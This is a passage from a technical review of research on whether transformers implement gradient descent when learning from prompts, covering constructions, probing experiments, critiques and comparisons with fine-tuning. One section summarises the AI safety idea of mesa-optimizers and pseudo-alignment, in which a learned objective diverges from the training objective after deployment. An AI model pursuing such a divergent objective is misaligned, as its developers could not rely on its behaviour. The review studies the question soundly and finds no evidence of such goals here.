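$$L_t(\Phi)=\frac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2 ,$$

where the matrix $\Phi$ is the small linear model. The transformer faces a new regression problem at every position and can use only the tokens up to that point.

Two other versions are harder. In one, the transformer receives only 5 numbers computed from a hidden state of 15 numbers. In the other, the state passes through a nonlinear network before being multiplied by $W^{*}$.

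### Preconditioning before a single gradient step

The proposed procedure begins with the copying layer described earlier, which joins each token to the one before it. If the hidden state has 15 dimensions and each token contains 5 numbers, the layer must gather at least three tokens to determine the state.

The obvious next stage would be to repeat the gradient step in every layer. Under a causal mask, however, this leads to the slow, order-dependent algorithm that Ding and colleagues analysed. Von Oswald and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the labels alone and changing only the current input. Let the columns of $S$ be the past inputs $s_1,\dots,s_{t-1}$, and let $1/\lambda$ be a ridge penalty. Ridge regression then predicts

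$$\hat s_{t+1}=\Big(\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}s_{t'+1}s_{t'}^{\top}\Big)\Big(SS^{\top}+\tfrac1\lambda I\Big)^{-1}s_t .$$

One gradient step from zero, with a learning rate of 1, produces the matrix in the first bracket. If earlier layers multiply $s_t$ by the inverse of the second bracket, that single step gives the ridge prediction. The computation at each position doesn't require residuals from other positions, so the mask doesn't interfere with it.

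Linear attention cannot invert a matrix directly, but it can improve a guess $z$ for the vector it needs. A simple rule is

$$z\leftarrow z+\alpha\Big(s_t-\big(SS^{\top}+\tfrac1\lambda I\big)z\Big).$$

In each layer, attention computes $SS^{\top}z$ with past inputs as keys and values and $z$ as the query. The proposed procedure uses Chebyshev iteration, a faster variant that also carries over part of the previous update.

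In the one-dimensional sequence 1, −1, 1, each state is −1 times the previous one, so the next token is −1. The two past inputs give $SS^{\top}=2$, and the first bracket is $-2$. A gradient step applied to the current input, 1, predicts −2, twice the correct value. With no penalty and $\alpha=0.2$, the preconditioning layers change the input from 1 to 0.8, 0.68 and 0.61, approaching 0.5. A gradient step after each of these layers would predict −1.6, −1.36 and −1.22, approaching −1.

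### Probes and a hard-coded comparison

Von Oswald and colleagues first trained linear self-attention on tokens that already contained the previous state. A single layer matched one gradient step almost exactly once they fitted both the learning rate and the starting matrix. With six layers, they could replace the 3,200 weights of each head with 16 numbers, and average this version with the original, with almost no loss of accuracy. But they found the compressed formula hard to interpret and could not connect it exactly to the proposed procedure, so the simple structure of the weights is not enough to show which algorithm the model uses.

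They then trained standard transformers with seven softmax layers on ordinary tokens and used linear probes to read their hidden states. At position 50, a probe on the first layer's output recovered token 49 almost perfectly, but the error rose quickly for earlier tokens. When the transformer saw only part of the state, a probe recovered tokens 46 to 49, which is consistent with the transformer needing to combine several observations.

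Two further probes were trained on later layers. One predicted the next token, and the other predicted the preconditioned input, $(SS^{\top}+\frac1\lambda I)^{-1}s_t$. Both became more accurate with depth and with longer context. The next-token result is weak evidence, because each layer had its own probe and in most networks the answer becomes easier to read closer to the output. The preconditioned-input result is more specific, but the Newton construction of Fu and colleagues also stores an approximate inverse times the input in each token, so this probe cannot distinguish the two methods.

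The hard-coded method used for comparison performs six preconditioning steps and one gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues tuned its parameters to minimize error rather than to imitate the transformer, but its error still fell with context length in almost the same way as the seven-layer transformer's. A three-step version matched a three-layer transformer about as well. On the two harder versions of the task, the method also described the transformers well when given suitable inputs, either several past observations joined together or the true nonlinear features.

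Matching at two depths is better evidence than matching only at the end, where every good method approaches least squares. But the errors are averages, and two methods with the same average error can make different predictions on individual sequences.

To test whether a softmax transformer could be running a procedure built for linear attention, von Oswald and colleagues replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When the states had enough dimensions, replacing any layer after the first hardly changed the loss. Only the first layer, which does the copying, clearly needed the softmax. The results for the later layers count against the idea that they find the most similar past token and copy what followed it, because such retrieval needs a strongly nonlinear softmax. In their simulations, retrieval also got worse as the dimension grew, while the error of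 least squares barely changed.

The result depends on the training data. When every sequence had the same $W^{*}$, even one linear layer did far better than a gradient step, and the probe for the preconditioned input worked poorly. The transformer had learned $W^{*}$ during training and did not have to infer it from each sequence. Natural text contains both patterns that stay the same across documents and patterns that are new in each one, so we can't draw a general conclusion about language models from this experiment.

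Von Oswald and colleagues also gave the trained transformers regression prompts of the form $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\dots$, a format absent from their training data. The error fell as the number of examples grew, but the models did worse than proper regression because the copying layer also forms the wrong pairs mentioned earlier, such as $y_1$ with $x_2$. With random inputs and an orthogonal $W^{*}$, these pairs carry no information about the answer but double the data matrix. In a long prompt, least squares on all the pairs therefore predicts only half the correct value and leaves a quarter of the squared error. Adding a trained separator token between examples improved performance considerably.

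### When next-token training leads to a gradient step

These experiments do not show which sequences make training produce gradient descent. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) answers this question for a single layer of linear self-attention. Here $W$ is diagonal, with complex entries of absolute value 1, so multiplying by $W$ changes each coordinate's angle but not its size. The tokens already contain the previous state, and the layer's weights start from a simple diagonal form.

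Their condition for gradient descent concerns the first state, $x_1$. Any product of powers of up to four different coordinates of $x_1$ must average to zero if at least one coordinate appears to the first power. Certain fourth- and sixth-order averages must also be finite and the same for every coordinate. Independent, identically distributed coordinates with mean zero and finite moments, such as Gaussian ones, satisfy the condition. When it holds, the off-diagonal weights receive no gradient and stay at zero, and training converges to a model that takes one gradient step from zero on the inner loss.

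Learning to take this step does not guarantee good predictions. In a long sequence, a coordinate that starts at $x$ contributes $x^2$ to the average data matrix at every position. With long training sequences, the learned step multiplies the correct next value of that coordinate by

$$\frac{\mathbb E[x^4]}{\mathbb E[x^6]}\,x^2 .$$

For a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the two averages are $3\sigma^4$ and $15\sigma^6$, so the factor is $x^2/(5\sigma^2)$. Its average is one fifth, the value Zheng and colleagues prove.

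This result is less bad than it sounds, because large coordinates dominate the squared error and the step predicts many of them better than the average suggests. By the same formula, the remaining error is 40 per cent of the error from always predicting zero. More context does not remove it. On long Gaussian regression prompts, by contrast, one gradient step becomes nearly exact because the data matrix approaches the same average each time. Here the matrix depends on the first state, so different sequences need different learning rates.

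The learned step recovers the true process if and only if a further condition holds. In the limit of long contexts, multiplying the current state by the average data matrix and the learned rate must return the current state, for every possible first state and every $W$. Gaussian first states fail this condition. It holds, for example, if the first state has a single non-zero entry, equal to $c$ or $-c$, in a random position. The required learning rate is then $1/c^2$ for every sequence.

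Zheng and colleagues break the first condition by fixing the first state as a vector of ones. The off-diagonal weights then receive a gradient, and they prove that the trained model does not perform plain gradient descent. It does if they block those gradients. In simulations with five dimensions and sequences of 100 tokens, training produced dense matrices with strong diagonals. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a kind of preconditioned gradient descent but have not proved it. So even for one linear layer and very regular sequences, next-token training leads to plain gradient descent only for some data.

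### Two readings of "mesa-optimizer"

The term "mesa-optimizer" comes from AI safety research, and "mesa" from a Greek word for "below". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". If training, the base optimizer, produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer and its objective is the mesa-objective. The term refers to the network itself, not to a separate agent inside it.

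Whether a system is a mesa-optimizer depends on how it works internally, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Matching an optimizer's predictions therefore cannot establish that a transformer is a mesa-optimizer. The probes matter because they provide evidence about what the transformer computes internally.

On a narrow reading of the term, a transformer that fits a linear model to its context is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because these algorithms search through possible parameters. They also cite earlier work in which recurrent networks learned optimization algorithms. Von Oswald and colleagues use the term this way to emphasize that the procedure comes from training. Even then, the term fits loosely, because the construction's weights contain only the arithmetic of one particular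 gradient, and it never computes the inner loss or compares alternatives.

The safety concern also requires a mesa-objective that can diverge from the base objective. Programmers choose only the base objective, and the two may agree in training but differ later, which Hubinger and colleagues call pseudo-alignment. Their example is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to reach red objects instead, and it would then go to the wrong place in a maze with blue doors. They are particularly concerned about objectives and optimisation procedures that generalise to the real world.

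An inner squared loss on a prompt is far more limited. It measures how well a temporary matrix predicts tokens that have already appeared, and reducing it changes the next prediction but doesn't involve choosing actions or planning for later events. The regression prompts above do show a mild mismatch between objectives. The transformer pairs all neighbouring tokens, which suits a dynamical system, and continues to do so on regression prompts, where half of the pairs are meaningless. This makes its predictions less accurate but doesn't make it pursue an outcome. Evidence that training can produce a least-squares procedure is therefore not evidence that a model has a goal of its own.

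### The Alignment Forum criticism

A powerful system with an accidental but harmless mesa-optimizer would be valuable for safety research. The post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, which appeared by May 2023, describes the hope of finding one in GPT. Its author, Blaine, blames the abstract of the 2022 paper by von Oswald and colleagues for encouraging such conclusions, although the paper's experiments use small models trained on regression.

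The criticism concerns the tasks as well as the size of the models. Like the French translation example, a prompt that lists some countries' capitals and then asks for Germany's mainly requires a language model to recognise the task, whereas a regression prompt contains all the information needed to find the rule. It is also unclear how to turn a question about capitals into a problem that gradient descent could solve.

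Blaine accepts the single-layer linear result but objects that the match with gradient descent weakens with softmax attention and feed-forward networks. He also distrusts GD++ because it adds adjustable parameters, and asks why it appears in two-layer loops but not in single layers. This is because only a later layer can use the inputs that GD++ changes.

The main objection is correct about the evidence in the 2022 paper. The wording complaint is a little harsh, since the abstract limits its claim to understanding the mechanism "at least in the domain of regression problems". The post ends with the question of whether single-layer transformers still resemble gradient descent without regression training. The later work on dynamical systems suggests that they do when each sequence has a new rule, but not when all sequences share one.

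In the comments, one reader suggests that GD++ closely resembles the ordinary dynamics of gradient descent on linear regression. Another compares the hypothesis with predictive coding, in which a network corrects its internal activity using the difference between what it predicted and what it received. A transformer might predict each token of its prompt internally and pass the errors forward. Blaine sketches how layers that do this could work but says there is no evidence that GPT contains them.

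Another comment cites the tuned lens, a set of linear readouts, one per layer, trained to predict the next token. The predictions improve from layer to layer, which might mean the model repeatedly updates a guess. Blaine replies that any network whose layers build useful features would show the same improvement. A single readout that worked at every layer would be better evidence. Readouts transfer between layers with only a small loss, but the loss tends to grow with the distance between the layers. The commenter agrees that the evidence is only suggestive.

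### Layers that solve the inner problem by design

If fitting a linear model to the context is useful, a designer can build it into the architecture. The mesa-layer of von Oswald and colleagues treats keys as inputs and values as labels, and applies the exact ridge solution to the query vector:

$$\Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}+\tfrac1\lambda I\Big)^{-1}q .$$

Without the inverse, the mesa-layer is linear attention. On the dynamical systems, one softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer did better than any other model tested, including the seven-layer transformers. Standard transformers approach this performance as they get deeper, which von Oswald and colleagues see as further support for their hypothesis. But these tasks suit least squares, so any sufficiently good model would approach the same performance.

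The original mesa-layer processes tokens one at a time, which makes training slow. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) instead use conjugate gradient, an iterative method for solving linear equations that can run for many positions in parallel. They also let the influence of older tokens fade. They trained their largest language model, which has a billion weights, on 50 billion tokens.

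The closest comparison is with Gated DeltaNet, which descends from Schlag and colleagues' error-correcting layer and takes one gradient step per token. All the models below have a billion weights and share the same overall architecture.

| Model | Recalling facts from the context, accuracy | Unscrambling words from 100 examples, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| MesaNet | 41.8% | 10.1% |
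| Transformer | 52.3% | 7.0% |

An exact solution therefore improves on a single step per token but requires more computation. MesaNet uses 30 solver steps by default, although a stopping rule reduced the average to about 9 with no loss of performance.

None of this shows that a standard transformer contains such a solver. Von Oswald and colleagues built the solving method into MesaNet, while training determines the keys and values and therefore which regression problems the layers solve. MesaNet's weaker recall also suggests that softmax attention does something besides fitting linear models. Softmax attention keeps every earlier token available, whereas a mesa-layer compresses the context into matrices of fixed size.

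## Whether pretrained language models meet the construction's assumptions

Ordinary language models have no built-in solver like MesaNet's, so the claim that they learn from prompts by gradient descent depends on what training produces. Shen and colleagues disputed that claim in a position paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2024. They compared the construction's assumptions with two pretrained models, LLaMA-7B from Meta and GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights.

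Shen and colleagues target the universal version of the claim, which a single exception would refute. They concede that this version "may be too strong" and think a restricted version would be more reasonable, but they could not tell which tasks or numbers of examples to restrict it to.

### Natural text as training data

Garg, Akyürek, von Oswald and their colleagues all trained transformers on prompts from the same family of tasks that they later used for testing. According to Shen and colleagues, this changes the problem by narrowing the tasks to one family and producing models that expect an unbroken series of inputs and labels. They consider it misleading to use the same name for these models' ability to learn from a prompt and the ability that language models acquire from ordinary text.

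This is a fair objection to treating regression results as evidence about language models. The later experiments with next-token training on dynamical systems partly answer it, because those sequences have no separate inputs and labels. But each of those sequences follows a new linear rule, and it is not obvious that text does the same.

Text does contain something like context examples, though. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, cite a 2024 finding by Chen and colleagues that parallel structures, pairs of phrases that follow similar templates within the same stretch of text, contribute substantially to a language model's in-context learning. So using earlier examples helps a model predict natural text, even without labels. But copying a template might help just as much as fitting a rule, so the finding doesn't show which method the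 model learns.

### A step size that depends on the number of examples

The construction's projection matrix, $P=\frac{\eta}{N}I$, depends on the number of examples $N$, but a language model has the same weights whether the prompt holds one example or fifty. Shen and colleagues ask how a transformer could arrive at the right value of $P$, and point out that the entries of $P$ go to infinity when $N=0$.

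It is harmless that $P$ becomes infinite when the prompt has no examples, because there is then no average loss to reduce and a layer with any finite $P$ would have no terms to add up. The dependence on $N$ is a problem for linear attention, whose predictions double when a prompt lists every example twice. Softmax attention largely avoids this problem because it divides by a sum with one term per example. The softmax models of Garg and colleagues had to handle a changing $N$, since they predict a label at every position in the prompt.

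In a text prompt, softmax attention is split between the labels and the other tokens. Suppose that each relevant label contributes 1 to the softmax denominator and all other tokens together contribute 3. One relevant label then receives a quarter of the attention, three share half, and nine share three quarters. Going from one label to nine triples the effective step size, while in linear attention with fixed weights it would grow ninefold.

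Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured how three pretrained models (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) divide this attention on prompts that pair sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. In the upper layers, some heads attend from the end of the query to the labels of sentences in the query's class. Gao and Gao fitted a softmax formula to this attention on prompts of 12 examples. The formula failed on prompts of 18 because each head's total attention to the matching labels stays roughly constant as their number grows. The attention to each matching label is therefore even closer to scaling as $1/N$ than in the calculation above.

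When no label occurs twice, the same heads have nothing to look up and default to attending to the start of the prompt, favouring no label. Qwen3-4B still answers with a label on 10 per cent of such prompts and Llama-3.2-3B on 67 per cent, so the default is much weaker in Llama.

The step-size objection applies to linear attention with fixed weights but not to softmax models. This reply to the objection is not evidence for gradient descent, though, because any weighted average of labels adjusts to the number of labels in the same way.

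### Zeros, rank and subspaces

In the construction, $W_K$ and $W_Q$ have a 1 for each input entry and zeros everywhere else. With $N_x$ input entries and $N_y$ label entries per token, the proportion of zeros is

$$1-\frac{N_x}{(N_x+N_y)^2}.$$

Shen and colleagues set the input and output dimensions to 4,096, the width of a token in LLaMA-7B. The construction's key and query matrices would then be more than 99.99 per cent zeros, and its value matrix $W_V$ would be about 75 per cent zeros if the starting model $W_0$ had none. Trained weights are rarely exactly zero, so Shen and colleagues counted the entries of LLaMA's matrices that fall below a small threshold. The proportion was much lower than the construction requires.

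But the number of zeros depends on the coordinates. Von Oswald and colleagues put the input in one half of the token and the label in the other to make the algebra easy, and there is no reason to expect a trained network to use the same layout. As shown earlier, rotating the key and query vectors together changes the individual matrices but not the attention scores.

The tokens can be rotated too. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this freedom to compress language models, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) spells out the steps. Multiply every token $h$ by a rotation matrix $Q$. Every matrix $W$ that writes into the tokens becomes $QW$, and every matrix that reads from them becomes $WQ^{\top}$. LLaMA normalises tokens with RMSNorm, which divides a token by its root-mean-square size. A rotation does not change that size, so the normalised token is simply $Q$ times the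 old one, and

$$WQ^{\top}\,Q\,N(h)=W\,N(h),$$

where $N(h)$ is the normalised token. The whole network computes the same function as before. (This requires first merging RMSNorm's learned scale factors into the next matrices. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, so a model that uses it needs a further conversion.)

A token with one input entry and one label entry is enough to show the effect on the zeros. Rotating the tokens, keys and query vectors by 45 degrees gives

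$$W_K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;QW_KQ^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

and $W_Q$ changes in the same way. The tokens $(3,5)$ and $(2,-1)$ have a score of 6 with either version, the product of their inputs. Yet three quarters of the first matrix's entries are zero and none of the second's. LLaMA's lack of zeros is therefore no evidence against the construction.

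The rank of a matrix, the number of independent directions it uses, does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Both matrices in the example have rank 1. By Shen and colleagues' count, the construction's matrices have half the maximum possible rank (4,096 of 8,192), even though 99.99 per cent of their entries are zero.

By this measure, real models are more restricted than the construction. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that the rank of $W_K^{\top}W_Q$ cannot exceed the size of one head, which is usually much smaller than the width of a token. In LLaMA-7B, the head size is 128 and the token width is 4,096. One head can therefore take a gradient step for a linear model with at most 128 input features, whereas the version Shen and colleagues describe needs 4,096. This is a better objection to the full-width construction than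 the missing zeros, but it only limits the size of the inner model.

The evidence on rank within a head's limit is mixed. In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) study weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. They prove that an equivalent penalty on two matrices acts on their product as a penalty on the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly the product acts in each direction. This pushes weak directions to zero. In language models with 125 million weights, stronger decay lowered the rank of both $W_K^{\top}W_Q$ and $PW_V$. The key and query matrices of LLaMA 2 7B also have the matching sizes that the theory predicts, but Kobayashi and colleagues do not report their rank. Han and colleagues, however, found nearly full rank in a fully trained OLMo-2 model with a billion weights. In their own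 training runs, raising the decay from the default of 0.1 to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of $W_K^{\top}W_Q$ but hardly affected that of $PW_V$.

Neither outcome would be strong evidence about whether a head performs gradient descent. A head that takes a gradient step on 128 features needs all of its 128 directions, but a head that does something unrelated might need them too. It would be more useful to test which information each matrix extracts. In the construction, the keys carry the inputs and the values carry the labels, and both come from the same token.

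Gao and Gao's experiments come close to this test. They swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, recorded the activations, and inserted some of them into a run on the original prompt. They measured the effect in nats, where one nat changes the odds between the two labels by a factor of about 2.7. In eight Qwen heads, inserting the values at the label tokens moved the answer 2.16 nats towards the other label, while inserting the keys moved it 0.56 nats away from that label. They then kept the labels and replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class. This time, inserting the keys in the same heads moved the answer 0.55 nats in the expected direction, while inserting the values moved it 0.10 nats in the opposite direction.

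So a label token in Qwen holds both the label and the class of the sentence before it, and attention reads them separately. Other heads, in the middle layers, copy the class to the label token, much as the copying layer in von Oswald and colleagues' proposal joins each input to its label. On this task, a pretrained model therefore meets the construction's assumption that one token holds both an input and its label, which had looked like one of its most artificial assumptions. However, the input part is very small, since one direction is enough to distinguish two classes.

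### Weights that keep changing

Shen and colleagues also compared checkpoints of GPT-J, copies of its weights saved between training steps 310,000 and 380,000. They tested each checkpoint with eight context examples on AGNews, which involves sorting news articles by topic, and on three other classification tasks. Accuracy hardly changed between checkpoints, while the entries of $W_K$, $W_Q$ and $W_V$ moved steadily away from their earlier values. They conclude that in-context learning works with many different settings of the weights, so a proof about one setting does not establish that it is equivalent to gradient descent.

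Different weight settings can implement the same construction. Rotating and rescaling the matrices can change every entry without changing a prediction, and weights can sometimes be swapped between layers. Averaging over all attention weights also mixes the heads that matter for AGNews with the many that don't.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) gives direct evidence that heads can change while an algorithm stays the same. It follows the Pythia language models through 300 billion tokens of training. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the model with 160 million weights, one head began copying the correct name after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, and other heads took over. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, the amount that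 each of the algorithm's three steps contributed to the answer stayed stable across checkpoints after the circuit had formed.

They checked this stability on only one task, and that task involves no context examples. Gao and Gao compare in-context learning across models, but not across training. They find the same lookup in all three models, but in different heads and at different depths. The heads that read the labels are in layers 21 to 29 of 36 in Qwen and in layers 14 to 27 of 28 in Llama.

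A model's weights can therefore change while the algorithm it implements stays the same, whether or not that algorithm is gradient descent. Shen and colleagues are still right that constructing one set of weights that implements gradient descent does not prove that GPT-J's weights do.

### The order of the examples

Their strongest argument concerns behaviour and does not depend on how a model arranges its weights. Let $M_{\Theta_0}$ be a pretrained model with weights $\Theta_0$, and let an algorithm use the examples $S$ to change these weights to $\Theta_S$. Shen and colleagues call the algorithm equivalent to in-context learning if the original model with the examples in its prompt always gives the same output as the changed model without them:

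$$M_{\Theta_0}(S,x)=M_{\Theta_S}(x)\quad\text{for all examples and queries } x.$$

Now put the same examples in two orders, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$. Writing the definition once for each order and subtracting gives their Theorem 1:

$$M_{\Theta_0}(\sigma_A,x)-M_{\Theta_0}(\sigma_B,x)=M_{\Theta_{\sigma_A}}(x)-M_{\Theta_{\sigma_B}}(x).$$

Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples before each step, so their order has no effect and the right-hand side is zero. If reordering the examples in the prompt changes the model's output, the left-hand side is not zero, and learning from the prompt cannot be equivalent to full-batch gradient descent. A corollary extends this result to algorithms that change only a small model inside the transformer, as the construction does.

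To compare how much the order of examples affects prompting and fine-tuning, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight AGNews examples in 10 random orders. They measured how much the probability of each token in the vocabulary varied between orders, then combined these figures into one score. They also fine-tuned the model on the same examples in the same orders, using three methods. One was full-batch gradient descent. The other two, Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), can depend on order because they take each step on only some of the examples. Prompting was much more sensitive to order than fine-tuning with any of the three methods. Qwen-7B and GPT-J gave similar results.

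The theorem and the experiment together refute exact equivalence with full-batch gradient descent, for any number of steps and any learning rate, but they do not refute versions of gradient descent that depend on the order of the examples. A transformer with exactly the constructed weights would also fail this test if it had a causal mask and more than one layer, because its predictions would depend on order too. In the earlier example with two one-dimensional context examples, two masked layers predict 0.15 in one order and 0.19 in the other.

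The comparison with SGD and Adam is meant to cover such versions, but it's less convincing because repeating the examples can remove the effect of order. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes over the eight examples and measured only every 20 passes. For example, if the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have labels 1 and 2, the hidden weights are $(1,1)$ and the correct answer for the query $(0,1)$ is 1. When the learned weights start at zero and each step fits the current example exactly, the prediction after one pass is 1 if $(1,1)$ comes first and 0.5 if $(1,0)$ comes first. With $(1,0)$ first, the prediction rises to 0.75 after two passes and 0.999 after ten, almost the same as in the other order.

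In line with this, Shen and colleagues report that fine-tuning became less sensitive to the order of the examples as it continued. LLaMA-7B has only 32 layers, so a forward pass might fit a few steps of gradient descent. Fine-tuning for a single pass over the examples would therefore be a fairer comparison than fine-tuning for 20 or more.

Some of the order sensitivity may also be unrelated to the learning procedure. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* identifies the causal mask as a possible cause. Gao and Gao found another influence in Qwen3-4B, where about two dozen heads suppress the most recently seen label. When they disabled these heads, the model became biased towards that label. A transformer could have such preferences for recent or early examples with almost any method of learning from them.

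Shen and colleagues could not test every part of the network that might serve as the inner model, and they conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". Their remaining experiments compare the outputs of prompting with those of fine-tuning.

### Lookup and error correction in newer models

Gao and Gao took a more direct approach, tracing how a current model gets from the examples to its answer. They report a lookup, "with no step that resembles a gradient update". About 20 heads in Qwen's middle layers write the class of each sentence into its label token. About 90 heads in the upper layers then compare the query's class with these stored classes and copy the matching labels. To test whether the circuit was sufficient, Gao and Gao kept only 122 to 189 heads active at the query in each of three models, along with the late feed-forward networks. All three still preferred the correct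 invented label at least as strongly as before.

The circuit is closer to gradient descent than this wording suggests. One gradient step from zero also gives a sum of labels weighted by similarity, and Dragutinović and colleagues showed that a softmax lookup can count as one step of kernel gradient descent for classification. But the circuit lacks error correction. A second gradient step would need residuals in place of the original labels, whereas the circuit's label tokens supply the label's identity.

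He et al. found a similar divide in transformers trained on regression. A single softmax head learns kernel regression, while several heads, some with opposite signs, together learn a gradient-descent predictor. The suppressing heads in Qwen also subtract, but their role is different because they act against the most recent label.

The task may explain part of the result. Gao and Gao limit their account to prompts with two classes and up to 12 examples, and a model that already represents the classes only has to look up which label goes with which class. When the classes depended on something the model did not represent in a linearly readable form, such as whether a number is odd or what a word's third letter is, more examples did not help. This is consistent with both a lookup and gradient descent on fixed features.

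Zhou and colleagues looked for error correction in a different kind of prompt. English speakers can say "A girl bought a guy a coffee" or "A girl bought a coffee for a guy", and hearing one structure makes people more likely to use it again. The effect is stronger when the structure is unusual for its verb, which psychologists call the inverse frequency effect. Gradient descent behaves similarly, because its steps grow with the prediction error. Zhou and colleagues measured how the first sentence in a prompt changed the probability of the second, using 22 verbs and 92,400 sentence pairs. GPT-2, Llama 2 and GPT-3 models showed the effect to varying degrees, and it was stronger in larger models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is error-driven in this case, but note that gradient descent is only one kind of error-driven learning.

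This conclusion relies on an argument from psycholinguistics that only error-driven learning can produce the inverse frequency effect. But Bayesian inference, which weighs possible explanations by how well they predict the text so far, can produce it too. Suppose that half of all writers use the rarer of two structures 10 per cent of the time and the other half use it 50 per cent of the time. A reader who knows this gives the rarer structure a 30 per cent chance of coming next. Seeing it once raises that chance to 43 per cent, a gain of 13 points, while seeing the common structure raises the common structure's chance from 70 to 76 per cent, a gain of only 6. The rarer structure changes the reader's expectations more because it is stronger evidence of which kind of writer produced the text. A language model that recognised familiar kinds of text could therefore show the inverse frequency effect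 without computing a gradient.

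## Comparing prompting with fine-tuning in pretrained language models

If transformers learn from a prompt by gradient descent, then putting examples in a language model's prompt should have much the same effect as fine-tuning the model on them, which changes its weights through further training. Researchers can test this on ordinary language tasks without knowing which circuit produces the answers. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested two GPT models this way in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* and concluded that in-context learning is "implicit finetuning".

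### Attention to examples as a weight update

Their argument begins with one attention head and a prompt in which the examples' tokens $x'_i$ come before the query's own tokens, the columns of $X$. Without the softmax and the scaling of the scores, the head's output for a query vector $q$ splits into two parts:

$$W_VX(W_KX)^{\top}q+\sum_i (W_Vx'_i)(W_Kx'_i)^{\top}q=(W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}+\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}})\,q .$$

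The matrix $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ gives the output without any examples ("zero-shot learning"), and the examples add $\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}}$ to it. A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of this form, with error signals in place of the vectors $W_Vx'_i$. Dai and colleagues therefore call the vectors $W_Vx'_i$ "meta-gradients".

This is the regrouping that connects linear attention with fast weights, and it holds for any tokens and any weights. Even if the prompt contained no examples and the value matrix were random, the sum would still look like a weight update. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, the value vectors contain prediction errors on the labels, so the update lowers a known loss. Dai and colleagues identify neither errors nor a loss. A loss can always be invented afterwards. For any nonzero matrix $M$, the function $-\mathrm{tr}(M^{\top}W)$ has the gradient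 $-M$, so a gradient descent step of size 1 adds $M$ to $W$. But this function has no minimum and doesn't measure how well anything fits the examples.

Removing the softmax also matters. In a left-to-right model, the examples' keys and values don't depend on the query that follows, so linear attention applies the same $\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}}$ to every query vector. With softmax, the weight on each example changes with the query, and attention to the examples reduces attention to the query's own tokens. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that standard attention may work in a more complex way.

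### Similarity scores and an untrained baseline

Dai and colleagues tested models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights on six classification data sets, with up to 32 examples in each prompt. For comparison, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, in a single pass over the same examples in the same order. The ordered pass avoids the objection that full-batch gradient descent ignores the order of examples.

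Putting examples in the prompt improved the smaller model's accuracy more than fine-tuning did. On AGNews, its accuracy was 46.3 per cent without examples, 65.3 per cent after fine-tuning and 79.2 per cent with the examples in the prompt. On SST2, a set of film reviews, the corresponding figures were 70.5, 73.9 and 92.7 per cent.

Dai and colleagues base their case on four measures of similarity:

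- Of the queries that fine-tuning corrected, prompting also corrected 86 per cent in the smaller model and 89 per cent in the larger.
- The changes that the two procedures made to the attention outputs had an average cosine of 0.19 and 0.23, against about zero for random changes.
- The prompted model's attention to the query's tokens had a cosine of 0.34 with the original model's and 0.44 with the fine-tuned model's (0.36 and 0.43 in the larger model).
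- The order in which the two procedures ranked the training tokens by attention had a correlation of 0.19 and 0.21.

The first measure makes prompting and fine-tuning look more alike than they are, because it ignores every query that only prompting corrects. On SST2 it is 92 per cent for the smaller model, but prompting was right on 93 per cent of all queries. The cosines are clearly above chance but small. If two changes have a cosine of 0.2, the part of either that lies along the other accounts for only 4 per cent of its squared length.

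Gradient descent often uses momentum, so they also tested an analogous change to attention, adding a decaying sum of earlier value vectors to its output. This raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9 to 54.7 per cent. The gain may have a simpler cause, because the extra term emphasises recent tokens, which they note is known to help language models.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in the second measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length 1 before subtracting the zero-shot output. If the zero-shot output is $(1,0,0)$, prompting adds $(0,\sqrt3,0)$ and fine-tuning adds $(0,0,\sqrt3)$, the two changes are perpendicular and their similarity should be zero. After scaling, however, the differences are $(-0.5,\,0.87,\,0)$ and $(-0.5,\,0,\,0.87)$, and their cosine is 0.25 because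 the zero-shot output no longer cancels out of either difference. Two unrelated changes of this size would therefore score higher than the GPT models did. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

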